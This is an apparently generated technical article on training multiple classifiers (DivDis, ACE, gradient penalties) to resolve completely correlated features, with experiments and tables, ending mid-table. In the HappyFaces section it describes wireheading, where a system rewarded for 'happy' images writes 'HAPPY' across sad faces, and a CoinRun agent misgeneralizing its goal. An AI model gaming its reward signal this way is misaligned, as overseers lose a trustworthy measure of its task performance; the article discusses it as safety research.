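# How far a list of alternative classifiers can capture concepts such as honesty and deception

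## Labels that more than one rule can explain

An image classifier usually learns to sort pictures into classes from examples that people have labelled. Suppose that every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground would both sort these pictures without a mistake, so the labels don't favour either one. The rules disagree on a picture of a cow on sand, which the animal rule labels "cow" and the ground rule labels "camel". Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use this as their running example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They propose training both classifiers, asking a person to label one such picture, and keeping the classifier that agrees with the person.

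The same problem occurs in medicine. In one set of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. Lee and colleagues point out that a standard classifier can learn to find the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones a doctor would want it for. It is much less clear whether the remedy for the cow and drain examples would also work for honesty and deception, which are not visual features.

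The labelled examples are the source data. The target data are unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the classifier, and here they would include some cows on sand and some camels on grass. A feature is any property of the input that can sort examples into classes. The intended concept is the rule the labellers had in mind, which here is the animal. A spurious feature, such as the ground, matches the labels in training but is not the intended concept.

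Correlation is complete when two or more features match the source labels without exception. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, write this as a correlation of exactly 1 between every pair of candidate concepts on the source data and less than 1 on the target data. Most earlier work on spurious features assumes a few exceptions, such as three cows in a hundred standing on sand, which an engineer could give more weight in training. This method can't work when correlation is complete, because there are no exceptions to weight.

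Lee and colleagues train one network with several output layers, called heads, rather than a separate network for each rule. Each head is a classifier on top of the shared layers. All heads must fit the source labels, and an extra term in the training loss encourages them to make different predictions on the target data. Ideally, each head learns a different hypothesis, meaning a rule that fits the source data and makes definite predictions on the target data.

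Disambiguation means choosing among the heads. The usual procedure is to have a person label the few target examples on which the heads' predictions differ most, then keep the head that is most accurate on them. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, this sometimes took only one label. Labelling a random sample also works, but it uses some labels on examples where the heads agree. A person can also choose a head without any target labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions that each head relies on.

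### Why training again gives the same rule

Ordinary networks tend to learn the same rule even when they are trained from different seeds, the numbers that set their random starting weights. Getting classifiers that follow different rules therefore takes special methods. The networks converge because of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the feature that is easiest to learn. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of wolves on snow and foxes on grass, where a classifier may ignore the animal and learn only to tell white ground from green.

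*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the simplicity of a feature by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to sort the examples by that feature as well as possible. In one of the paper's synthetic data sets, each example has 50 coordinates. On one coordinate, positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, so the boundary needs only one piece. On each of the other 49, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four. Any one of the 50 coordinates is enough to predict the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the coordinate that needs one piece.

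Shah and colleagues found the same with images. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR data joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one always with a truck. To test which half a trained network relied on, they replaced one half of each test image with a randomly drawn one. Performance fell to chance when they replaced the digits but stayed essentially the same when they replaced the photographs, so the network had learned nothing useful about cars and trucks from 50,000 labelled images. In another synthetic data set, the networks still relied on the simpler feature, a straight cut, even though noise limited the best such cut to 95% accuracy and the banded coordinates allowed 100%.

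When one feature was simpler than the others, networks trained independently with different random seeds learned the same boundary. When Shah and colleagues made all the features equally simple, different networks learned different ones. A new seed can therefore change which of several equally easy features a network learns, but it does not lead the network to learn a hard feature instead of an easy one. Combining many networks into an ensemble, a common way to make predictions more robust, does little when one feature is easier because every member relies on that feature.

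More labels of the same kind should not help either. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model learning as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description of the data. The total is the length of the rule plus the length needed to describe the labels given the rule. The second part grows with the data, so a complicated rule that predicts better eventually gives a shorter total than a simple one. They predict that networks will move from simple shortcuts to complex features at that point, and networks did so on a partly synthetic benchmark. But when the ground and the animal are completely correlated, the ground predicts the labels exactly as well as the animal does. The labels then take the same length to describe under either rule, so on this account the longer rule never gives the shorter total, however many cows on grass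 one adds.

Simplicity bias describes what networks usually learn from ordinary training, but they may be able to learn harder rules. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that use the photographs in the MNIST-CIFAR images, where larger networks, regularization and ensembles had all failed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to search for the harder rule deliberately.

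The other qualification is that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. This is why the demonstrations use artificial data where the features are known in advance. They supply a definition and a proof for networks with a single hidden layer. The bias also appears outside small image networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which the bias is strong enough that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data sets. Still, nobody can count the straight pieces in a boundary between honest and deceptive text, so these results do not establish in advance which features of a text a network will learn easily.

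### The set of rules that fit

How many rules are there to choose from? Let F be the set of all rules that the network can express, and let L(f) be the risk of a rule f, meaning its expected error on data like the source data. Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set as

F(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε },

where ε is a small number. The animal rule and the ground rule both belong to it. So do a great many rules that no person would think of, for instance one that goes by the animal in bright pictures and by the ground in dark ones. Because the animal and the ground always agree in the source data, this hybrid makes no mistakes there. Holding back some labelled source examples for a later check does not help, since every member of the set gives nearly the same answers on those as well. Lee and colleagues conclude that a learner ought to spread its belief over the whole set. They also concede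 that the set is far too large for that.

They shrink the unmanageable space of functions by using the unlabelled target data. Given n target examples x₁, …, xₙ, they treat two rules f and g as the same if f(x) = g(x) for every one of these examples, even if the rules work in entirely different ways inside. This leaves a finite set of distinct rules, each identified by the labels it gives the n examples. With two classes there are at most 2ⁿ of them, or 1,024 for ten pictures, so a handful of heads will normally cover only a small part of the set.

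The outcome of this step also depends heavily on the target data. If the unlabelled pictures include no cow on sand and no camel on grass, the animal rule and the ground rule give the same answer for every picture and count as one entry in the list. Training for disagreement cannot then separate the two rules, and labelling those pictures cannot help to choose between them. Somebody has to collect examples on which the intended concept and its rivals differ, though at most a few need labels.

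### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Daniels and colleagues describe the method of Lee and colleagues as developed at the same time as their own. The Daniels method grew out of AI safety research by Stuart Armstrong, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and later of the company Aligned AI. Armstrong started from a problem he calls model splintering, in which the features someone used to build a concept or a goal stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending the concept to cases where this happens.

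Franklin, Armstrong and colleagues use death as an example of a label that more than one rule can explain. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart was a good definition of death because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain followed. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People switched to defining death as brain death, and might have to change the definition again if medicine learned to repair brains. Franklin and colleagues claim that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. If so, the features of honesty are as liable to stop occurring together as those of death were.

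Daniels and colleagues formally define the task for classifiers as using labelled source data and unlabelled target data to produce a classifier that reproduces the desired concept on the target data. When the concepts are completely correlated, these data do not determine the answer, so they set an intermediate goal of learning one classifier for each correlated concept and choosing between them later.

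In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong said that an old concept can have one real successor, several or none. Energy before relativity is not quite the same concept as energy after it, but the later concept clearly descends from the earlier one. Temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The air and fire of the ancient Greeks have no real successor in modern physics. Armstrong considers extrapolation easy when the older, messier concept approximated a precise one that was there all along. He thinks this was mostly true in physics but not for human values. Legal equality grew out of many conflicting urges towards fairness, and he suspects that people who started again from the same urges might build something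 else.

A label on a cow in the desert settles which head is correct because everybody agrees that it is a cow. If honesty is more like temperature, two heads could each capture a legitimate version of it, and the label used to pick between them would record the labeller's choice.

In the interview, Filan objected that the Bitcoin blockchain keeps reaching new lengths, so for any concept one can invent a version that works as usual until the next block and then flips to its opposite. The original concept and the invented version both fit everything seen so far. Armstrong agreed that the set of possible extrapolations is always huge and growing, but he held that the set of useful and acceptable ones is not, and he did not see the explosion of combinations as much of a problem. He would exclude rules that flip for no visible reason by using a penalty for complexity and people's own views about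 how their preferences should behave. Armstrong's answers became tentative when Filan asked how one would program this.

The near-optimal set provides a partial, more mechanical answer. A rule that flips only on inputs absent from the target data gives the same labels there as the rule that never flips, so it doesn't add an entry to the list. This takes care of the blockchain rule as long as no block triggers a flip on the target data. But the list can still include odd rules that disagree on the target data, like the one that switches between animal and ground depending on the brightness of the picture.

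### Two questions to test

Armstrong complained that many people assume his approach is mainly about choosing between extrapolations by asking a human, which he called a stopgap for current systems. He considered it one of the bigger challenges to have the right extrapolation among the candidates at all. If he is right, the proposal depends on what gets onto the list, and the intended concept can be missing from it in two separate ways.

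A list of practical length may be too short when many features fit the labels. In Armstrong's example, each labelled image shows a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, because almost any piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, is enough to sort the images. Which features matter depends on the unlabelled images. If these show zeros above ones and ones above zeros, the top and bottom digits are the useful pair. If they mix half of one digit with half of another, many more features give conflicting labels, and two classifiers may learn two features that nobody wanted.

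The second question is whether the intended concept is simple enough to be on the list. Armstrong gives the example of an AI system trained on videos of happy people. "Produce videos of happy people" fits the training data best, but the intended interpretation is "make people happy". He expects that a system with a good model of the world could find the intended interpretation without too much difficulty, and certainly more easily than an interpretation that involves stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief but says he has not proven it. Deception may also be too complex to be on the list, because it depends on what the speaker believes and what they want the listener to believe. A network may find plenty of easier ways to sort a set of labelled statements.

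Adding more heads helps if the intended concept is about as easy to learn as the alternatives and was missed only because there were too few heads. If the concept is much harder to learn, more heads help only when the search can find it at all. For example, ten heads that respond to the colour of the ground, its texture or the height of the horizon are no better than two if none of them responds to the animal.

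## Two features: smiling faces, tanks and waterbirds

In 2022 two teams, one at Stanford (Lee and colleagues) and one at Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, tried the proposal on tasks for which they had chosen both competing features beforehand. These tasks test whether training can get two heads to use different features at all, since networks tend to use the same one by default. The length of the list is not a problem here, because two heads are enough to cover two features.

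### How DivDis trains the heads

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. Training adjusts the shared network and its heads together to reduce a sum of three terms.

The source loss keeps every head accurate on the labelled examples. For head i it is

S(i) = average of −log pᵢ(y | x) over the source examples,

where pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that the head gives to the correct label y for the picture x. The loss is close to zero only if the head is confident and right on nearly every source example.

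A penalty on mutual information makes the heads differ on the target data. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. For heads i and j it is

I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b)) ],

with the sum running over all pairs of answers a and b. Here p(a, b) is the probability that head i answers a and head j answers b on the same target example, and pᵢ(a) and pⱼ(b) are the probabilities of each answer on its own. If the two heads are statistically independent, p(a, b) equals pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b), so every logarithm is zero and the penalty is too.

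Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information between the heads' answers rather than reward the heads for disagreeing as often as possible, because two heads can always disagree while using the same feature. Suppose one head looks at the animal, and another answers "camel" whenever the first answers "cow" and the reverse. They disagree on every target picture, yet both use only the animal. If each head answers "cow" half the time, the penalty is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, since in both cases one answer determines the other. The penalty falls to zero when they agree on half of the pictures, because knowing one answer then doesn't help in guessing the other.

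A head could also escape this penalty in a useless way, by answering "cow" for every target picture. A constant answer reveals nothing about any other head, so the mutual information is zero. DivDis therefore has an optional third term that compares each head's mix of answers with an expected mix q:

R(i) = Σ pᵢ(a) log₂ [ pᵢ(a) / q(a) ].

An engineer who expects the classes to be about as common in the target data as in the source data can copy q from the source labels. The whole quantity to minimise is

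Σ S(i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ R(i),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two penalties. Each training step costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, because the network has to process a batch of target pictures as well as a batch of source pictures.

Suppose the target pictures in the cows and camels example are split equally among cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. The source labels fix the answer for cows on grass and camels on sand. If a rule gives one answer to each kind of picture, four rules fit those labels: go by the animal, go by the ground, answer "cow" if either one points to a cow, or answer "cow" only if both do. The "either" rule calls three quarters of the pictures cows and the "both" rule only one quarter, so the class-balance term penalises them if q is half and half. The animal rule and the ground rule are balanced and independent of each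 other, and they are the only pair among the four for which both penalties are zero.

But the penalties are also zero for some unwanted pairs. One head could classify by the animal in bright pictures and by the ground in dark ones, while the other did the opposite. If brightness is unrelated to the animal and the ground, these two heads are also balanced and independent. The formula does not favour the clean pair over these hybrids, but the network's simplicity bias presumably does, since a hybrid has to detect the animal, the ground and the brightness.

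So DivDis works partly against simplicity bias and partly with it. Lee and colleagues point out that only one head can learn the simplest rule, so the other has to learn a different one. They observed this on a small synthetic task with points on a plane. The labelled points lay in the upper left and lower right quadrants, so either a vertical or a horizontal line could separate the classes, and the unlabelled points lay in all four quadrants. For roughly the first hundred training steps, the two heads had similar boundaries and their mutual information rose. Then one head's boundary moved towards the vertical line and the other's towards the horizontal one. The method still found both lines after Lee and colleagues added noise that made the vertical one imperfect and harder to learn.

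DivDis scores each target example x by Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, the total distance between the heads' predictions, to find the examples on which the heads disagree most. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments and found that this was enough to pick the better of two heads.

### Waterbirds on land

Their best-known test uses Waterbirds, a set of composite images that each show a waterbird or a landbird on a background of water or land. In the original version, most birds are on the matching background. Lee and colleagues removed the few exceptions from the source data to make the correlation complete, and called the result Waterbirds-CC. The target data kept all four combinations of bird and background.

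The measure here is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst. Average accuracy can hide the fact that a classifier has learned the background, because such a classifier is right about every bird that appears where one expects it. Ordinary training on Waterbirds-CC reached an average accuracy of 60.5% but a worst-group accuracy of only 7.0%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. DivDis reached 82.4% on the worst group.

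Lee and colleagues made similar tasks from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, and from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" often accompany contradictions. The table gives the worst-group accuracies. Group DRO is an older method that gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss.

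| Task | Intended feature | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | type of bird | background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | attractive | smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC-3 | wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | heavy makeup | big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
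| MultiNLI-CC | relation between sentences | negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The 7.0% and 82.4% results are not directly comparable, because DivDis had unlabelled target pictures and 16 target labels, and ordinary training had neither. Lee and colleagues expected Group DRO to fail as well, since it had no exceptions to weight. A fairer test is to give other methods target labels too. Lee and colleagues tried adding labelled exceptions to ordinary training, and also retraining only the last layer of a finished network on a balanced set of labelled target pictures. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128.

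Another comparison on Waterbirds-CC separates the two stages of the method. Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently, then used target labels to choose between them, as DivDis does with its heads. Worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, barely above the 34.8% for the same kind of ensemble without this selection step. The labels helped little because neither network had learned to recognize the birds well enough. This is direct evidence for Armstrong's view that getting the right candidate onto the list is harder than choosing it.

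The CelebA results are more mixed. On CelebA-CC-2, where the intended feature is whether the person is attractive, the chosen head misclassified almost a third of the worst group. It may have learned a blend of attractiveness and smiling, or attractiveness may be harder to learn than the type of a bird, since people disagree about who is attractive and the labels record somebody's opinion. The reported accuracies don't show which explanation is right, but they give some reason to expect worse results than 82.4% when the intended concept is a matter of judgement.

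CelebA-CC-3 is the only task in the table on which DivDis did worse than ordinary training. The most likely reason is that wavy hair was already the easier feature to learn. Ordinary training averaged 87.0% on this task, so the network must have relied mostly on hair even without DivDis, and training two heads to differ then reduced accuracy. An engineer can't identify such a task in advance, because that requires target labels.

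Older methods can also outperform DivDis when the source data do contain exceptions. In the usual version of CelebA, the classifier must recognise hair colour, which is strongly but not perfectly correlated with gender. JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the examples it first got wrong, reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst group when engineers could use group labels to tune it. DivDis reached 55.0%.

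Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on Shah and colleagues' images, which join a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Ordinary networks had ignored the vehicles in these images. When the digits and vehicles were completely correlated, older methods recognised the vehicles no better than chance, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. A heat map of one source image showed one head relying on the digit and the other on the photograph. The network could therefore learn the harder feature once the second head could no longer rely on the easier one.

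In two experiments, nobody had planted the second feature. In the first, Lee and colleagues used the chest X-rays with the drains, sampling the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain. They measured how often the classifier ranked an image of a collapsed lung above an image without one. For patients with no drain, this rose slightly, from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. The second experiment used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the classifier has to find tumours in samples from a hospital not included in its training data. DivDis reached 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of the other methods tested. Lee and colleagues did not name two features that the heads had separated in this experiment, so the score is evidence that the method helps, but not that each head had learned something a person would recognise.

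### Smiling faces with words on them

Aligned AI published a benchmark called HappyFaces in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. Armstrong told AXRP that the company began with images because they seemed easiest and had some commercial use. It had also considered CoinRun, a simple platform game. Agents trained with the coin always at the far right learned to run to the right, and ignored the coin when someone moved it.

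Each HappyFaces image is a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of face and word. Entrants must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without using any information about which combination an unlabelled image shows. A validation set contains equal numbers of the four combinations, and the company held back a similar set for testing.

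The right classifier depends on its purpose: the expression matters for recognising emotions, and the word for extracting text from images. Aligned AI therefore wanted entrants' systems to produce both classifiers and then ask a person about an image in which they conflict, rather than guess. The company considers this a better use of the person's time than asking them to label any unfamiliar image, because the answer establishes the classifier's purpose as well as that image's label.

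Armstrong described the same images to AXRP as a small model of wireheading, where an AI system interferes with the signal that measures its success instead of doing the task. Suppose a system receives reward for images labeled "happy" and then gains the ability to change the text in its images, so it can write "HAPPY" across a sad face. Before it had this ability, the expression and the word always matched, so there was no reason to distinguish them.

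Images in which the face and the word conflict are called cross types, and the mix rate is their share of the unlabelled data. A method that needs fewer of them is more useful, because conflicts may be rare when a feature first begins to come apart. The company's eventual aim was a method that could notice the problem from a single image. HappyFaces accordingly has two scores:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right on more than 90% of the test images;
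- the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method gets 1.

Aligned AI reported a performance of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 0.903. The scale effectively starts at 0.75, because two classifiers that both classify by the word would be right about every word and about half of the expressions without learning anything about faces. Measured from that floor, 0.925 is 70% of the way to a perfect score and 0.903 is about 61%. Some of the shortfall in the average is unavoidable, since a mix rate of 0% provides no conflicts between word and expression from which to learn that there are two features.

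The company compared its own method with DivDis, which tends to work best when about half of the target images are cross types. The company had not yet published its method, so outsiders could not check why it did well with few conflicts. Three years later, Daniels and colleagues published a description of the approach, an algorithm they call ACE.

### The tank story, rebuilt

Faces with words across them are artificial, and Waterbirds images are composites. Aligned AI also tried a case with ordinary photographs, based on a decades-old machine learning story that is probably untrue. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, quotes a version from 1998. In it, the Pentagon trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorts the team's photographs perfectly, but its results on a new set are random. Someone eventually notices that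 in the original set, the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

Leask and colleagues collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, which reverses the weather in the story but keeps the same problem. They trained a classifier on these pictures, starting from CLIP-ViT, an image network already trained to match a very large number of pictures with captions. The classifier perfectly separated the training pictures they displayed, but failed to separate new pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. In a sample of 30 new pictures, most of the 15 it rated more tank-like had no tank.

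Their algorithm then produced a second hypothesis. To identify it, Leask and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most strongly. They say the two most extreme pictures were enough to show that the new classifier detected tanks, and that it then sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly. The same pictures also showed what the original classifier had been doing. Comparing classifiers this way has an advantage over collecting more labels, because a person who sees where two classifiers disagree learns something about both.

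The experiment provides limited evidence because Leask and colleagues gave no accuracy figures, number of training pictures or description of the algorithm. A reader who asked for technical details, saying it was hard to know what to take from the post without them, was told that a forthcoming paper would include them. The experiment also started from CLIP, which had probably been trained on pictures of tanks with captions that mentioned tanks, so the intended concept may have been easy to find among the network's existing features. The result is encouraging for concepts that the network has already learned, but it is weak evidence about concepts that it has not.

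### Whether two classifiers are enough

One reader of the HappyFaces announcement suggested removing the exceptions from Waterbirds, as Lee and colleagues had done, to make an equally hard but more natural test. A commenter named Koen raised the more basic objection that the benchmark looked like a clustering problem, which involves sorting unlabelled data into groups.

Koen described a simple way to attempt it. A program sorts the unlabelled images into four groups and finds the two that also occur in the labelled data. The other two groups are smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY". Putting the smiling faces with the labelled happy images and the unsmiling faces with the labelled sad images gives the expression classifier, and doing the reverse gives the word classifier. Koen did not expect this to win, because the clustering step ignores some of the information in the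 labels. But Koen argued that if such a general method did badly, that might be a sign that more than two classifiers are needed to prepare for every possible split.

Counting the possibilities supports the objection. Suppose the smiling people in the labelled images also all wore glasses and the unsmiling ones did not. Six of the eight combinations of face, word and glasses would then be missing from the labelled data. A rule that gives one answer to each combination could label those six in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Three of these rules follow a single feature, and two heads could not cover even those three. Real photographs of faces also differ in age, hair and lighting, so a program that sorts them into four groups could easily find four that have nothing to do with expressions or words.

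In another exchange in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, someone planning a competition asked how to prevent entrants from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only the text and the other only the face. The reply was to ask entrants not to cheat like this, because they would be using their own knowledge of what the features are. Entrants who complied would still know from the task that there are two features, and would build two classifiers. The designers of HappyFaces and Waterbirds-CC chose both features in advance, and both features in the tank example came from the old story. Armstrong acknowledged this in the AXRP interview, saying that having only two models for HappyFaces reflects a human judgement about which features are important.

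Koen agreed that cropping would be cheating on a benchmark, but said that a customer buying a safety product from a startup should want it to contain as much knowledge of the problem as possible. Aligned AI replied to this remark but not to the earlier one about the number of classifiers. It agreed that companies should employ engineers who know their product, and said it had meant HappyFaces as a toy model of monitoring. Engineers would train a model and watch it in use, and the tool would help them detect and correct unexpected cases in which features no longer occur together.

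This is more modest than claiming a general solution, and it gives engineers a sensible role in judging which hypotheses matter. But someone still has to decide how many classifiers the tool should train. The designers of HappyFaces could choose two because they had made the images, but an engineer surprised by a split in a deployed model doesn't know how many to choose.

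## Four features in one image

Planting more than two features in the same images is one way to find out how much the number of classifiers matters. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) did this by extending Shah and colleagues' images, which pair a digit with a vehicle. Each new image, called a collage, is a square of four small grey tiles. One tile shows a handwritten zero or one from MNIST, and another shows a photographed zero or one from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. A third shows a pullover or a coat from Fashion-MNIST, and the fourth shows a car or a truck from CIFAR-10.

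In the 51,200 training collages, all four tiles match the label, so a rule can fit the labels by using any one tile. A collage in class 0 has two zeros, a pullover and a car, and one in class 1 has two ones, a coat and a truck. Four test sets show which tile a network has learned to use. In each set, one tile matches the label and the other three vary at random. A network that uses only the handwritten digit, for example, scores almost 100% on the MNIST test and about 50% on the others.

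Some tiles are easier to classify than others. Teney and colleagues measured this by training the same small network on collages in which only one tile matched the label. Its accuracy was 99.7% on MNIST, 89.7% on SVHN, 77.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 68.7% on CIFAR. These figures are upper limits for a network that receives each tile at only 8 by 8 pixels. When all four tiles matched the label, ordinary training produced networks that used the MNIST tile every time. Among 32 networks with different random seeds, the highest accuracy on any other tile was 51.2%.

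### Pushing networks apart by their gradients

Teney and colleagues train many separate networks at once and penalise pairs of networks that respond to the same parts of the image. They measure the response with the input gradient, which records how much a network's score for its chosen answer would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For networks gᵢ and gⱼ and a training image x, the penalty is the dot product

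δ(i, j) = ∇gᵢ(x) · ∇gⱼ(x).

The penalty is large when both networks are sensitive to the same pixels in the same direction, and zero when they are sensitive to entirely different pixels. Training minimises the usual error on the labels plus this penalty, summed over all pairs of networks and all training images.

A short approximation explains why this should change the predictions on new images. Near a training image x₀, a network's output is roughly

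g(x) ≈ g(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇g(x₀).

The labels force every network to give about the same output at x₀. If the gradients differ, the outputs move apart as x moves away from x₀. The method therefore encourages disagreement on new images without training on any, whereas DivDis needs unlabelled target data. As with DivDis, somebody has to choose among the networks afterwards.

They had first tried training the networks one after another, each with a penalty for resembling the earlier ones. On the collages, each new network used another pixel of the handwritten digit, and none used a different tile. Armstrong had warned about such fragments of a digit. Training all the networks together worked much better. For each of the four tiles, every run with 32 networks produced some that used that tile, and the best network for one tile was usually close to chance on the others.

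Lee and colleagues later ran DivDis on the same task with two heads and with four. For more than two heads, they averaged the mutual information penalty over all pairs of heads. Their unlabelled target collages mixed the contents of the four tiles at random. The table gives the accuracy of the best network or head for each tile, so its figures apply only if someone always picks the best one.

| Method | Networks or heads | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR |
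|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | 32 | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 8 | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 16 | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 32 | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 64 | 95.5% | 80.9% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 96 | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis | 2 | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
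| DivDis | 4 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Oracle (only this tile matches the label) | 1 | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Training more networks with the gradient penalty improved the results, but slowly. Going from 8 to 96 networks raised the CIFAR score by six points, which left it seven points below the ceiling. Teney and colleagues attribute the drop on SVHN between 8 and 16 networks to noise, since the results varied a lot from run to run. They also found that even in large collections, more networks relied on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tiles than on the others. They do not guarantee that a collection of any given size will include the wanted rule.

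### DivDis with the right number of heads

Lee and colleagues call it "crucial" to give DivDis the correct number of heads, and they expected two to do poorly on four features. With two heads, the one that scores 98.1% on MNIST follows the handwritten digit almost everywhere, so it must be near chance on the other tests. The 66.5% on SVHN and the 62.5% on Fashion-MNIST must then both come from the other head. That head has apparently learned a blend of the two tiles, unless the scores are averages over runs in which it learned different tiles. A person choosing between these heads would find one that follows the digit and one with no clear meaning. Teney and colleagues had warned that too few models could produce such entangled features, and that too many could split one useful rule into several partial ones.

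Four heads did better on every tile, but the CIFAR score rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%. Four heads covered 63% of the distance from chance to the ceiling on SVHN, 59% on Fashion-MNIST and 18% on CIFAR. Lee and colleagues describe four heads as competitive with up to 16 separate networks under the gradient penalty. This is fair for the three easier tiles, but on CIFAR four heads did worse than even eight of those networks.

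The pictures might have been too small, since a truck loses much of its detail in an 8 by 8 grid. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with twice the resolution in each direction, and the best of four heads reached 52.7% on CIFAR. The gradient penalty did much worse on these larger images. When Lee and colleagues implemented it, none of the 16 networks learned anything beyond the MNIST tile. They think this is because the method compares networks pixel by pixel, which makes it sensitive to the number of pixels, while DivDis compares only the answers.

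Training one head for each of the four features still gave a low score on CIFAR, the hardest of them, perhaps partly because the network's capacity was limited. The four heads share all their layers except the last, and the whole network has 3,496 parameters, about as many as one of the separate networks. A network of that size can learn the CIFAR tile to 68.7% on its own, but here the shared layers had to represent all four tiles. Sharing layers also hurt the gradient penalty, leaving even 32 networks at chance on everything except MNIST.

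### Counting the rules that fit

Four heads are the right number only if each one learns a single tile. The labels are consistent with far more than those four rules. The calculation below, which is not from either group's papers, shows how many. It treats each tile as a feature with two values, 0 and 1, that the network can read without error.

With k such features there are 2ᵏ combinations of values. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination. The training labels fix only two of these answers, because the training images contain only the combination with all zeros and the one with all ones. The other 2ᵏ − 2 answers are free, so the number of rules that fit is

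N(k) = 2^(2ᵏ − 2).

This gives four rules for two features, as in the cows and camels example, 64 for three features, and 16,384 for the four tiles of a collage. A fifth tile would raise the number to more than a billion. With k features, only k of the rules depend on a single feature.

If one could somehow train every rule as a head, choosing among them would be comparatively cheap. Lee and colleagues prove that, to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

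m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen target labels, where Δ is the difference in error between the best head and the second best. Among all 16,384 rules, the nearest rival to the right one differs on a single combination out of 16, so Δ is 1/16. At 95% confidence the formula gives about 6,900 labels, compared with about 2,600 for four heads separated by the same gap. The list is 4,096 times as long, but it needs less than three times as many labels. Training the heads is the obstacle, and so the method depends on its penalty to pick out a few good rules.

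### Which lists the penalty accepts

Suppose the target data contain every combination equally often, as Lee and colleagues' mixed collages were meant to. As with the cows and camels, both of DivDis's penalties are then zero if each head answers 1 for exactly half the combinations and any two heads agree on exactly half. With two features, only the intended pair met this condition. Three features are already enough to break the pattern, as one can check by hand. Call the features A, B and C:

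| Values of A, B, C | Training label | Reads A | Reads B | Reads C | Odd number of 1s | B, reversed when A = 1 and C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
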